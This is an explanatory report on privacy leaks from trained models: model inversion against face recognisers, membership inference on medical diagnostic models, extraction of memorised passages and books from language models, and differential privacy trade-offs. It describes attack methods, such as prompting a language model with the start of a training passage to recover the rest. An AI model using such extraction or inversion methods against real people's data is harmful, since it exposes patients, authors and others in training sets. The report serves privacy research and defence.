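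Training on these photographs alone would make the network too inaccurate, so the method combines them with ordinary training. For this photograph, the loss is

L(x, Ann) + λ min_δ L(x + δ, Ben),

where L is the ordinary training loss and λ sets the weight of the altered photographs. For ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, λ was 0.04 and δ could change each number by at most 0.00015.

The researchers trained ten such networks, five chosen at random to use the new method and the other five to use ordinary training (λ = 0). PPA's attack accuracy was 84% against the ordinary networks and 6.5% against those trained with the new method, a difference of 78 points with a margin of error of 3.

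Lower accuracy can't account for the reduced leakage. In the main comparison, test accuracy was 93.9% with anti-adversarial training and 95.8% for the undefended network. The early-stopped network was less accurate than either and still leaked 63%. Even λ = 0.01 gave most of the benefit, with an attack accuracy of 9.9%. Raising λ from 0.04 to 0.15 lowered test accuracy to 89.9% but didn't reduce leakage further.

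The cost is extreme sensitivity to adversarial changes:

| Largest change to each number | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, anti-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 93.9% |
| 0.00001 | 96.0% | 11.9% |
| 0.0005 | 89.9% | 0% |
| 0.0025 | 12.2% | 0% |
| 0.0025, by an adversary who can only send queries | 89.4% | 10.1% |

(The altered photographs come from a separate validation set, which is why one figure rises slightly.)

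Anti-adversarial training adds the clearest danger when outsiders can only query the network, because an adversary who has the weights can already fool the undefended network most of the time with changes of 0.0025. Nearly all query-only attacks failed against the undefended network, but most succeeded against the one with anti-adversarial training. For a face recogniser that controls who enters a building, this vulnerability could be worse than the leak the training prevents.

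The protection still worked when Smith and colleagues changed PPA's loss and step size. Across two architectures and two photo collections, the highest attack accuracy was 10.9%, or 12.8% with the robust evaluator. IF-GMI was more accurate in one of Torp and colleagues' tests, reaching 18.8% on CelebA, compared with 79.3% against the undefended network.

These low scores are more convincing than most because the standard evaluator usually errs by scoring attacks too high. In one of Ho and colleagues' tests, an evaluator accepted 97.6% of the PLG-MI reconstructions that did not show the target person. With anti-adversarial training, both the standard and the robust evaluators rejected nearly all the reconstructions.

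The random assignment shows that the training method caused the drop in attack accuracy, but the network may still hold a visible likeness while faint patterns divert the search, as in the bird experiment. Changing the loss and step size doesn't specifically filter out those patterns. An attacker might do better by averaging gradients over altered copies of each image, which helped Peng and colleagues against ordinary networks. Smith and colleagues regard the training method as a way to demonstrate the trade-off, "not a practical defense".

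### Are predictive power and leakage still two sides of the same coin?

Accuracy does not by itself make a network reveal what people look like, at least under the attacks researchers have tried. One recogniser is 93.9% accurate but yields a recognisable face about 6% of the time, which is a counterexample to Zhang and colleagues' claim.

Their theorem is unaffected, because it doesn't distinguish visible features from faint patterns and assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power. Real attackers have to search for images, and the harm depends on whether someone can recognise the result.

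The claim is still a reasonable rule of thumb for ordinary training, which doesn't steer a network away from visible features. As a network trained this way gets better at recognising people, it probably learns more about their visible features, so its accuracy and leakage rise together. This would explain why leakage follows accuracy within one architecture but varies so much between defences.

Visible features are the best-supported of the three explanations, but almost all the evidence comes from photographs, mostly of faces. With other kinds of data, a model that relies on features people can't see may be no safer. In the warfarin attack, the secret was a gene variant, and a correct guess reveals it whether or not a person could see the pattern behind the guess.

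## Do larger models expose more individual training records?

Model size had no consistent effect on how well attackers could reconstruct a likeness of a class. The evidence is clearer for individual training records, such as one patient's X-ray or one passage of text. Larger models usually expose more of these records when the training data stays the same, but often don't when the data grows along with the model.

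### Patients hidden by an average

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, tested membership inference on diagnostic models trained on seven clinical datasets.

| Dataset | Type of data | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Skin photographs | 16,523 | Unknown |
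| FairVision | Images of the retina | 28,542 | 28,542 |
| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 |
| PTB-XL | Electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 |

The attack works because a model is often slightly more confident about a record it trained on than about a similar new one. According to *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, an attacker needs access to the target model, a copy of the record (perhaps from a cyberattack) and their own models that use the same type of data. The attacker submits the record to the target model and uses the other models to judge whether the target model's confidence is unusually high.

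Most earlier studies attacked one model and pooled the results for all records. Knolle and colleagues instead trained 200 target models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients, so that about 100 models had trained on any given record and 100 hadn't. They converted each model's confidence p in the correct diagnosis to ln(p/(1 − p)) and scored the record by

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out)/√(σ_in² + σ_out²)).

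Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the converted confidence for models trained with the record ("in") and without it ("out"), and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The AUC is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that wasn't. An AUC of 0.5 means the attacker can only guess, and 1 means they can always tell. If the "in" and "out" means are 3 and 2 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUC is 0.92.

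A patient's score is the highest score among their records, because identifying one record as part of the training set is enough to show that the patient's data was used. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates exaggerates the risk a little. With 100 models on each side, the score of a perfectly safe record has a standard error of about 0.04, so a patient with 18 such records might score 0.57 by chance, but noise of this size can't produce a score near 1.

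In all seven datasets, a small group of patients was highly vulnerable, although the pooled results were close to guessing. Such a small group barely changes the average. If 10 patients in 1,000 have an AUC of 0.99 and the rest have 0.51, the average is 0.515. An organisation that reported only the average would miss the 10 vulnerable patients and conclude that its model was safe.

Some patients remained exposed even when the attacker had only part of the record, such as one of the 12 signals in an electrocardiogram, or a patient's age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. The attack also doesn't always require hundreds of models. With a single ready-made reference model, it reached pooled AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65 against two public X-ray models. But the members and non-members in that test came from different hospitals, so the attack may have partly detected differences between the hospitals.

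### More exposed patients in larger models

The main experiments used networks with about 1.5 million parameters, but Knolle and colleagues also trained larger networks on the skin photographs and on CheXpert to study the effect of size. The table shows how many people in the skin dataset had an AUC of at least 0.95. The paper gives a parameter count only for the smallest network, so the other counts in the table are those of the standard versions.

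| Network | Parameters | Image size in pixels | People with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-2 | 1.5 million | 64 × 64 | None |
| WRN-40-4 | about 9 million | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | about 86 million | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | about 86 million | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

The largest jump, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, is between two networks with the same architecture and almost the same number of parameters. They differ in input image size, so this jump is not evidence about parameter count. The step from WRN-40-4 to ViT-B/16 changes both the model size and the architecture, from a convolutional network to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Only the first step compares networks of the same kind but different model sizes, and 1 in 10,000 of this dataset is one or two photographs. The dataset has no patient identifiers,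 so the researchers had to count every photograph as a different person.

CheXpert showed a similar trend, though the attack was generally less successful there. Better diagnosis can't explain why the larger models exposed more patients, because the vision transformers diagnosed CheXpert's X-rays less accurately than the smaller convolutional networks.

Knolle and colleagues explain the trend with a theory about rare cases. If a condition looks much the same in a thousand patients, a model can learn it from 999 of them, and the last patient's record makes almost no difference. If only one patient has an unusual form of the condition, the model can learn that form only from that patient's record. Learning it may help the model diagnose similar patients later, so the theory predicts that the most accurate models will fit such records closely. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI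 are greater than previously thought*, Knolle adds that the deeper analysis in larger models creates the small changes in probability that the attack detects. The CheXpert result suggests that a larger model can fit unusual records more closely without becoming more accurate.

The theory also predicts that rare kinds of patients will be more exposed. The researchers compared the highest-scoring 1% of records in four of the datasets with each dataset as a whole. In the emergency department data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, had 126% more records in the top 1% than expected, Black patients had 31% more, and cancer patients had 18% more. Mammograms with findings that suggested cancer were nearly 13 times as common in the top 1% as expected, even though the models had learned to predict only breast density. Small groups were generally the most over-represented,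 but the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate, so other factors must matter too.

Training with record-level differential privacy reduced the risk. At ε = 1, some patients' risk still exceeded the limit that the guarantee implies for a single record, because they had contributed several records.

Knolle and colleagues leave open whether the same inequality extends to attacks other than membership inference. Their experiments don't show that X-rays are easier to reconstruct from larger models than from smaller ones.

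A follow-up paper, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), reports a harm that can occur without an attacker. Training on a patient's past records shifted a model's predictions for that patient's future records, sometimes even after their health had changed. The model seems to be partly recognising the patient instead of the disease, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

### Passages that a language model can repeat

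To invert a classifier, an attacker has to run a non-convex search for an input. A language model generates text, so an attacker can skip this search, give the model the start of a training passage, and check whether it continues the passage word for word. This attack is called extraction.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the GPT-Neo family, four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on the same 825 gigabytes of text. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the start of the passage, reproduced its last 50 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly. In a sample with many repeated passages, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share memorised by 19 percentage points.

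Larger models might just be better at guessing text, so the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the difference must therefore come from GPT-Neo having trained on the passages.

The effect of size was smaller in a random sample of the training text. Given the first 950 tokens of a 1,000-token passage, the largest model completed it 7% of the time and the smallest 4%. Supplying more text also helps the attacker. In the sample with many repeats, the largest model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

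The same paper reports an exception to the rule that larger models memorise more. A 66-billion-parameter model from another family, OPT, memorised a smaller share of the text than the smallest GPT-Neo model, despite being about 500 times larger. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and used a somewhat different collection of text. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered, but a difference in training data can evidently outweigh a large difference in size.

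### How many bits a parameter can hold

Measuring what a model *can* store requires data with no general patterns to learn. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings of 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a string contains 704 bits. A model that has memorised a string gives it a high probability, so the string can be encoded in fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the amount memorised.

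As the researchers added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold about 5,100 of these strings. Doubling the bits used to store each parameter raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Later work supports the finding that capacity is proportional to model size, but not the exact number of bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test with random labels on its own family of small models. Capacity grew roughly linearly with parameter count, but at only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that capacity for random binary sequences depended mainly on parameter count, and that larger models memorised faster.

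Real text has patterns, so Morris and colleagues had to separate memorisation from general knowledge of language. They compared the target model with a reference model that stands for that general knowledge. The number of bits memorised about a passage x is

max(0, log₂[p_target(x)/p_reference(x)]).

If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the target gives it 2⁻⁴⁰, the target has memorised 60 bits about it. By this measure, memorisation of text rose with the number of parameters and fell as the training set grew.

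The second effect can be very strong. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise at most about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, which is far too little to store an average passage. As with the hospital data, though, a low average doesn't protect every record, because a model may memorise some passages completely and others not at all.

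### Separating size from data and repetition

Morris and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the success of a simple membership inference attack from the ratio of a model's capacity to the size of its training set. They then tested the formula on two larger models. The scores below range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect attack.

| Parameters | Training passages | Predicted score | Observed score |
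|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In each pair of rows, the larger model has about 12.6 times as many parameters and as much training data, and the attack is about as successful on both models. On this account, a larger model is riskier for the average passage only if its developer doesn't increase the training data in proportion.

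Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested the same question in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using a stronger attack with 128 reference models. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million passages, the attack became steadily more successful as size increased. When they trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, the trend disappeared. The AUC was 0.59 for 10 million parameters, 0.70 for 85 million, 0.55 for 489 million, 0.65 for 604 million and 0.55 for about a billion. The researchers had expected roughly equal scores and couldn't fully explain the differences.

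Repetition raised the risk even when model size and total training stayed the same. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a full dataset, and another of the same design for two passes over half of it. The AUC was 0.62 for the first and 0.74 for the second. For a 140-million-parameter model trained in a single pass, the AUC peaked at 0.75 with about a million passages and was lower with much smaller or larger datasets. With the smaller datasets, training may have been too short for the model to fit any passage closely.

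A randomised experiment is the strongest design for separating these causes. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies, book passages and other texts into the training data of language models, choosing at random how often each text appeared, from 0 to 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They conclude that the risk depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole dataset, so if a password appears once, a model memorises it better when the dataset is smaller. Models could also forget texts that appeared only early in training.

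Comparisons of published models show the same mixture of causes. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, studied 20 models from six families. Larger models memorised more than smaller ones in the same family, but the rate differed by up to 100 times between families, and more capable models did not always have higher rates. OLMo3 memorised a smaller share of its data than OLMo2 models of the same size, which Chen, Han and Miyao attribute to OLMo3's larger dataset.

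They also found that size changes what a model memorises. Small models mostly memorised text with a rigid structure, such as computer code. In the Pythia family, ordinary prose made up 5.5% of the memorised passages at 1 billion parameters and 8.6% at 12 billion. Many personal details appear in prose, so the total share memorised may understate how much the privacy risk grows with model size.

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares two sizes more cleanly, because it trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters under the same conditions. The smaller models repeated less of their training text but were also worse at other tasks.

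### Whole books behind a low average

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) examined 200 books and 14 models. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, repeating this throughout the book. The table shows how much of two novels lies in passages that a model would produce at least 1% of the time. The three models in the table had all trained on both books.

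| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The researchers randomly sampled passages from the book collection and could extract only about 0.6% of them from Llama 3.1. But they got the model to generate almost all of *Harry Potter* from just the first few words. An author can't tell from this average whether their own book is at risk.

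Larger models generally memorised more, but the two Llama models in the table differ greatly despite being almost the same size. The differences between developers were even larger. Llama 3.1 had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist* at a looser threshold of 0.1%, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4% and 6%. For *Sandman Slim*, size made almost no difference.

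Popular books were often the most exposed, whereas in the medical data, rare kinds of patients were. The two attacks measure different things. Extraction tests whether a model can reproduce a record, which is easier if the record appeared many times. Membership inference tests whether including a record changed the model, which is easier to detect if nothing else in the data resembles it. In one of Hayes and colleagues' tests, 713 of the 1,000 passages that membership inference ranked as most likely to be training data were. But extracting even the easiest of these would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

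### Reconstructing images from the weights

For small image classifiers, an attacker with the weights can sometimes recover training images themselves. As with softmax regression, the weights can be a weighted sum with one term per training image. This holds for certain ReLU networks that sort images into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. If training continues long after the network classifies every image correctly, theory predicts that its weights θ will approach, apart from their overall scale,

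θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ f(x_i; θ).

Here f is the network's score for an image, and ∇_θ f is its slope with respect to every weight. Each λ_i is positive or zero, and it can be positive only for the training images closest to the boundary between the two classes. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022) searched for images x_i and multipliers λ_i that satisfy this equation. They recovered many close copies of training images from small, fully connected networks trained on a few hundred images.

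Width matters because every weight supplies an equation. Suppose a network has 1,000 units in its first hidden layer and trains on 500 images of 3,072 numbers each. That layer has about 3.1 million weights, while the images contain about 1.5 million unknown numbers. With 100 units, the layer would supply about 0.3 million equations, too few to determine all the images. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) extends the attack to convolutional networks and more than two classes, and reports that it works better when a network has more units relative to the number of training images.

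An attacker who has enough equations may still be unable to solve them, because this search is also non-convex. The successes so far involve small networks and small training sets, so they are weak evidence about a large face recogniser trained on many thousands of photographs.

### Why inversion can stay the same

A likeness of a class consists of what its examples have in common. Every photograph of Ann helps a face recogniser learn what she looks like, and a fairly small network can store that. Once the network has learned her appearance, extra parameters add little for an inversion attack to find, but they can store details specific to one photograph, such as an odd expression or a lamp in the background.

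Suppose a small and a large network both give Ann's name a probability of 0.9 on new photographs of her. On her training photographs, the small network still gives 0.9, but the large one gives 0.99. On the log-odds scale that Knolle and colleagues use, the large network's confidence rises from 2.2 on new photographs to 4.6 on training photographs. If confidence varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1, membership inference has an AUC of about 0.96 against the large network and 0.5 against the small one. But Zhang and colleagues' theorem averages over the whole population, and the two networks behave identically on new photographs, so the theorem gives no reason to expect inversion to produce a better likeness from the large network.

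The larger network in this example overfits, which Yeom and colleagues link to membership inference. Knolle and colleagues took steps to prevent overfitting and still found highly exposed patients. On average, a model can perform almost as well on new data as on training data while fitting a few unusual records much too closely.

The network that Torp and colleagues trained on shuffled names is an extreme case of the same separation. It had memorised its training photographs, but an inversion attack recovered almost nothing from it. For networks trained normally, the evidence comes from separate experiments. Koh and colleagues measured inversion across networks of different sizes, and Knolle and colleagues measured membership inference. A direct test would run both attacks on the same networks, changing only their width.

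The difference between a likeness and a record also depends on how many training examples a class has. If a face recogniser was trained on only one photograph of someone, it can't separate the person's appearance from the details of that photograph, so a good reconstruction of the class may be close to a copy of the training record.

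## How should model capacity be weighed against privacy?

A developer controls a model's leakage only indirectly, by choosing the model's size, how long to train it, what its classes stand for, how many records to take from each person, who gets the weights, and whether to train with differential privacy. A choice that protects individual records may do nothing to hide what a class looks like, so the developer first has to decide which kind of leak would do harm.

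| Choice | Effect on the likeness of a class | Effect on individual records |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters, same data | No consistent effect | Usually more exposure |
| Shorter training | Less exposure, but lower accuracy | Probably less exposure |
| One class per person instead of one per diagnosis | A reconstruction now shows somebody | Little direct evidence |
| More records from each person | A clearer likeness, if each person is a class | More chances to identify the person |
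| Publishing the weights | Allows the strongest attacks | Allows attacks that need the weights |
| Differential privacy | Little proven protection | A provable limit for each record |

The choice of classes can matter more than any other choice. If a hospital trains the same network on the same scans to identify patients instead of diagnoses, each class represents one person.

Keeping the weights private helps, but it isn't enough by itself, since some attacks need only the predicted names.

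### What four points of accuracy bought

The tradeoff between accuracy and privacy is clearest for training time. When Torp and colleagues stopped training a ResNet-152 early, its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 91.7%, and the accuracy of the PPA attack fell from 88.1% to 63.4%. The attack lost about six points of accuracy for each point the model lost.

Early stopping nearly doubled the error rate, from 4.2% to 8.3%. That rate is measured per photograph, whereas the attack's success rate is measured per reconstruction. Suppose an attacker makes one reconstruction of each of the 530 people in the training data, and the recogniser handles 1,000 photographs a day. Early stopping lowers the expected number of successful reconstructions from 467 to 336, but raises the expected number of mistakes from 42 to 83 a day for as long as the model is in use. Whether 131 fewer exposed people justify 41 more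 daily mistakes depends on how heavily people use the model and how much harm a mistake does, and the ratio includes neither.

The ratio also varies within this one set of experiments:

| Network | Attack and measure | Full training | Stopped early | Points of leakage per point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | PPA, right person ranked first | 88.1% | 63.4% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-152 | PPA, right person in the top five | 98.2% | 87.5% | 2.6 |
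| ResNet-152 | IF-GMI, right person ranked first | 99% | 89% | 2.4 |
| ResNet-18 | PPA, right person ranked first | 90.3% | 62.0% | 4.7 |

Early stopping gave the same network less than half as much protection against IF-GMI, the stronger attack, as it did against PPA. A developer who relied on the PPA figure would therefore overestimate the protection.

Each ratio also comes from only two trained networks, so it can't be extended to other accuracies. Extending the first ratio linearly would predict no leakage at about 81% accuracy, but the same researchers' undefended ResNet-152 for CelebA still leaked 50% under PPA at 83.8% accuracy. TL-DMI also offers a better trade-off than early stopping, since it reduced leakage much further at about the same accuracy.

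### Why private training favours smaller models

Unlike making a model smaller, differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any one training record can influence the model. A developer might therefore keep a large model and rely on private training to limit the risk, but this is difficult because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter's update.

Suppose DP-SGD limits each example's gradient to a length of 1, averages the gradients over a batch, and adds noise with standard deviation s for each of the M parameters. The average gradient can't be longer than 1, but the noise has a typical length of s√M. With s = 0.0001, that length is 0.1 for a million parameters, 1 for 100 million and 10 for 10 billion. *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) proves that, in linear regression, the error from DP-SGD's noise grows with the number of parameters.

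Larger batches reduce the noise because the average covers more examples. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026), a study of the Muon training algorithm, reports that the best batch size was 15 to 300 times larger with differential privacy than without it. At that batch size, the noise was about as long as the longest permitted gradient. By the formula above, a model with 100 times as many parameters needs a batch about 10 times larger to keep the noise at that length. Each example also takes about 100 times as much computation, so each step takes about 1,000 times as much.

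McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. From the results, they estimated which combination of model size, batch size and number of steps would give the lowest loss for a given amount of computing, privacy and data. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model would have about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training.

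Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The same amount of computation can therefore train the 10-billion-parameter model on about 170 billion tokens (17 per parameter) or the 100-million-parameter model on about 17 trillion, counting repeats (170,000 per parameter). The smaller, private model needs the extra tokens mainly to average out the noise.

For a given amount of data and level of privacy, more computing eventually stops improving the model. With one text from each of 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss levelled off at about 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. To reduce the loss further, a developer needs data from more people or a larger ε, which weakens the privacy guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

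A small private model and a large one with the same ε have the same formal guarantee, so the small one doesn't necessarily leak less. It is just more useful when the privacy budget is limited.

### A billion parameters with a guarantee

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with ε of at most 2. At its release, it was the largest privately trained language model with public weights. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The final loss was within 1% of what the developers' revised scaling law had predicted, which suggests that such laws still hold somewhat beyond the model sizes McKenna and colleagues trained.

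The developers tested memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with had memorised a detectable amount of its training data.

The price was a large loss of ability:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, not private |
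|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, so private training set the model back by about five years. Gemma 3's newer training recipe may account for part of the gap between it and the privately trained model.

The guarantee also applies to each sequence rather than each person. Google sampled some documents as many as seven times and counted each copy separately. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, ε could be as high as 14, which lets the passage change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 1.2 million. Someone whose details appear on hundreds of web pages gets no useful guarantee, although the memorisation test suggests that the model rarely reproduces its training data.

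Private training can also make a model produce more false claims. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) further trained a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then asked it to write articles from their titles. The test included 124 articles on AI, mostly about products and models that didn't exist when the original model was trained. On these subjects, an automated checker judged 32.9% of the model's claims correct before the further training, 37.7% after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. At ε = 8, the model had therefore learned nothing measurable about them.

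The checker often disagreed with people about whether the source supported a claim, but human judges also found more unsupported claims in the private model's output. In further experiments, a fact had to appear several times before a privately trained model learned it. Differential privacy is supposed to hide what only one record contains, so some of this loss is unavoidable. But the model made up other facts in place of the missing ones instead of leaving them out.

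A smaller model trained without differential privacy avoids these drawbacks, but it can still repeat its training text, as even Carlini and colleagues' smallest model did. If a single leaked passage would do serious harm, using a smaller model is a weak substitute for training with differential privacy.

### Starting from public data

Few hospitals have data from a billion people, and few need it, because they can start with a network that someone else has trained. The network then has less to learn during private training.

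*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) tested this on chest X-rays. On CheXpert, with ε of at most 1, a network trained from random weights scored 52.9, one pretrained on everyday photographs scored 67.2, and one pretrained on chest X-rays scored 78.0. A network trained from random weights without privacy scored 64.9, so pretraining raised the score by more than privacy lowered it. But the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the patients whose X-rays were used for pretraining, so they need some other protection.

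Larger models can also do well under private training. *DP-SelFT* (2026) tests three sizes of language model on judging whether one sentence follows from another. After private training of all their weights at ε = 5, they scored 57.5, 71.0 and 77.7, apparently from smallest to largest. Training only selected layers raised the scores to 59.8, 72.0 and 79.7. *DP-SelFT* argues that controlling the noisy updates becomes more important as models grow.

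This seems to conflict with the scaling laws, but those laws describe training from scratch, and McKenna and colleagues leave fine-tuning as an open question. A model that already has useful features needs only small changes, and much of the noise may fall in directions that hardly affect its output. For a developer who starts from a public model, the number of parameters trained on the private data may matter more than the total.

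### What official guidance asks for

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Its Opinion 28/2024 addresses when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside data protection law (EDPB, 2024). The authorities must judge each case separately. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of obtaining personal data about the people in the training set, either from the model itself or through queries, must be insignificant "for any data subject".

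Those last words rule out relying on an average, which hid the most exposed patients in Knolle and colleagues' experiments.

The opinion considers model size only relative to the amount of training data. Ideally, a developer's documentation should include the ratio of training data to parameters and an analysis of its effect. This fits the evidence on language models, whose memorisation depends on capacity relative to data. The ratio is a poor guide to how well an attack can recover a person's likeness. When both models are trained on the same photographs, the ratio is about five times lower for ResNet-152 than for ResNet-18, but PPA was slightly less accurate against ResNet-152.

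The opinion's list of factors includes methods that improve generalisation and reduce overfitting, which count in the developer's favour, but it doesn't include accuracy. These methods can protect individual records. However, inversion generally worked better when Zhang and colleagues used dropout and extra photographs to help networks generalise. A face recogniser could therefore do well on this factor and be easier to invert.

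The opinion lists model inversion among the attacks developers could test against, citing the 2015 attack on face recognisers and GMI. According to the opinion, passing a test is evidence that a model resists only the attacks tested. Authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

Some models can't count as anonymous, because their purpose is to provide personal data about people in the training set. The opinion's examples are a model that imitates someone's voice and one that uses personal data from training to answer questions about a specific person. A face recogniser that names the people it was trained on arguably belongs in the same category. If so, its developer would have to comply with data protection law regardless of the model's size.

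The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI called *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). NIST says that larger generative models are, "intuitively", more susceptible to exact reconstruction, but it doesn't name size as a risk for classifiers. It mentions a theoretical result that a model must memorise some training labels to be nearly as accurate as possible, which links accuracy to the exposure of records. Otherwise, it treats accuracy mainly as something lost by protecting privacy. The taxonomy's web page lists only minor corrections since it came out in March 2025.

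The taxonomy could mislead a developer into thinking that differential privacy reliably mitigates model inversion. It places model inversion under data reconstruction and later says that differential privacy mitigates data reconstruction by definition. But it also explains that inversion recovers typical examples of a class rather than the training data itself, and differential privacy doesn't reliably hide what is typical of a class.

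NIST also recommends attacking a privately trained model to check its protection, partly because organisations often choose a large ε, such as the 19.61 used for the 2020 US census. Software errors are another reason to check. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) examined several published implementations and found that most gave noticeably weaker guarantees than claimed, even on a training set of 60,000 images.

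A developer can also choose an acceptable level of risk first, then calculate how much noise it requires. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) gives a tighter bound on how well an attack could do at a given noise level. For a classifier of small photographs with a risk target of 0.25, this allowed less noise and raised accuracy from 65% to 68%.

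### A limit on the model or a measurement of the risk

NIST deliberately leaves organisations to decide how to weigh capacity against privacy, and neither it nor the EDPB sets a maximum model size. The argument for a smaller or closed model is that it limits the harm if a defence later fails, since nobody can withdraw published weights and attacks keep improving. If a developer had published a face recogniser because negative label smoothing did well in its first tests, the people in the training data would have had no remedy once Smith and colleagues adapted the attack.

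In a press release from the Technical University of Munich, Knolle's team calls for strict control of access to medical models. The researchers expect the privacy problem to become much worse as models grow unless developers take countermeasures. Knolle gives the hypothetical example of a former cancer patient applying for extra health insurance. The insurer learns that a tumour model was trained on the patient's data and raises the premium, and the patient may never find out why.

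The same team also wants developers to assess the risk to each patient before releasing a model, which is the main alternative to a fixed limit on model size. A size limit could forbid a large model that exposes nobody and allow a small one that exposes a few patients completely. It could also reduce accuracy, which would harm patients too. In the warfarin study, the models with strict privacy would have led to more deaths.

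Measurement has weaknesses too. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models for each dataset, which is feasible with 1.5 million parameters but hardly with a billion. The result also depends on what the developer measures. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* averages four measures into one score and labels a model high risk above 65% and low risk below 55%. VGG16 scored as high risk, MobileNetV2 as medium and ResNet50 as low. But on the measure closest to attack accuracy, VGG16's reconstructions were the least accurate of the three, so a different weighting could have changed the order. The ten classes were everyday objects and animals, so a "high risk" label didn't mean that anyone's privacy was in danger.

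Developers should usually base decisions about model capacity on measured privacy risk, because parameter count predicts that risk too poorly. The tests have to cover the kind of leak that matters, report the risk to the worst-affected people as well as the average, and include attacks adapted to the model's defences. A developer who can't afford such tests has a good reason to keep the weights private and choose a smaller model.

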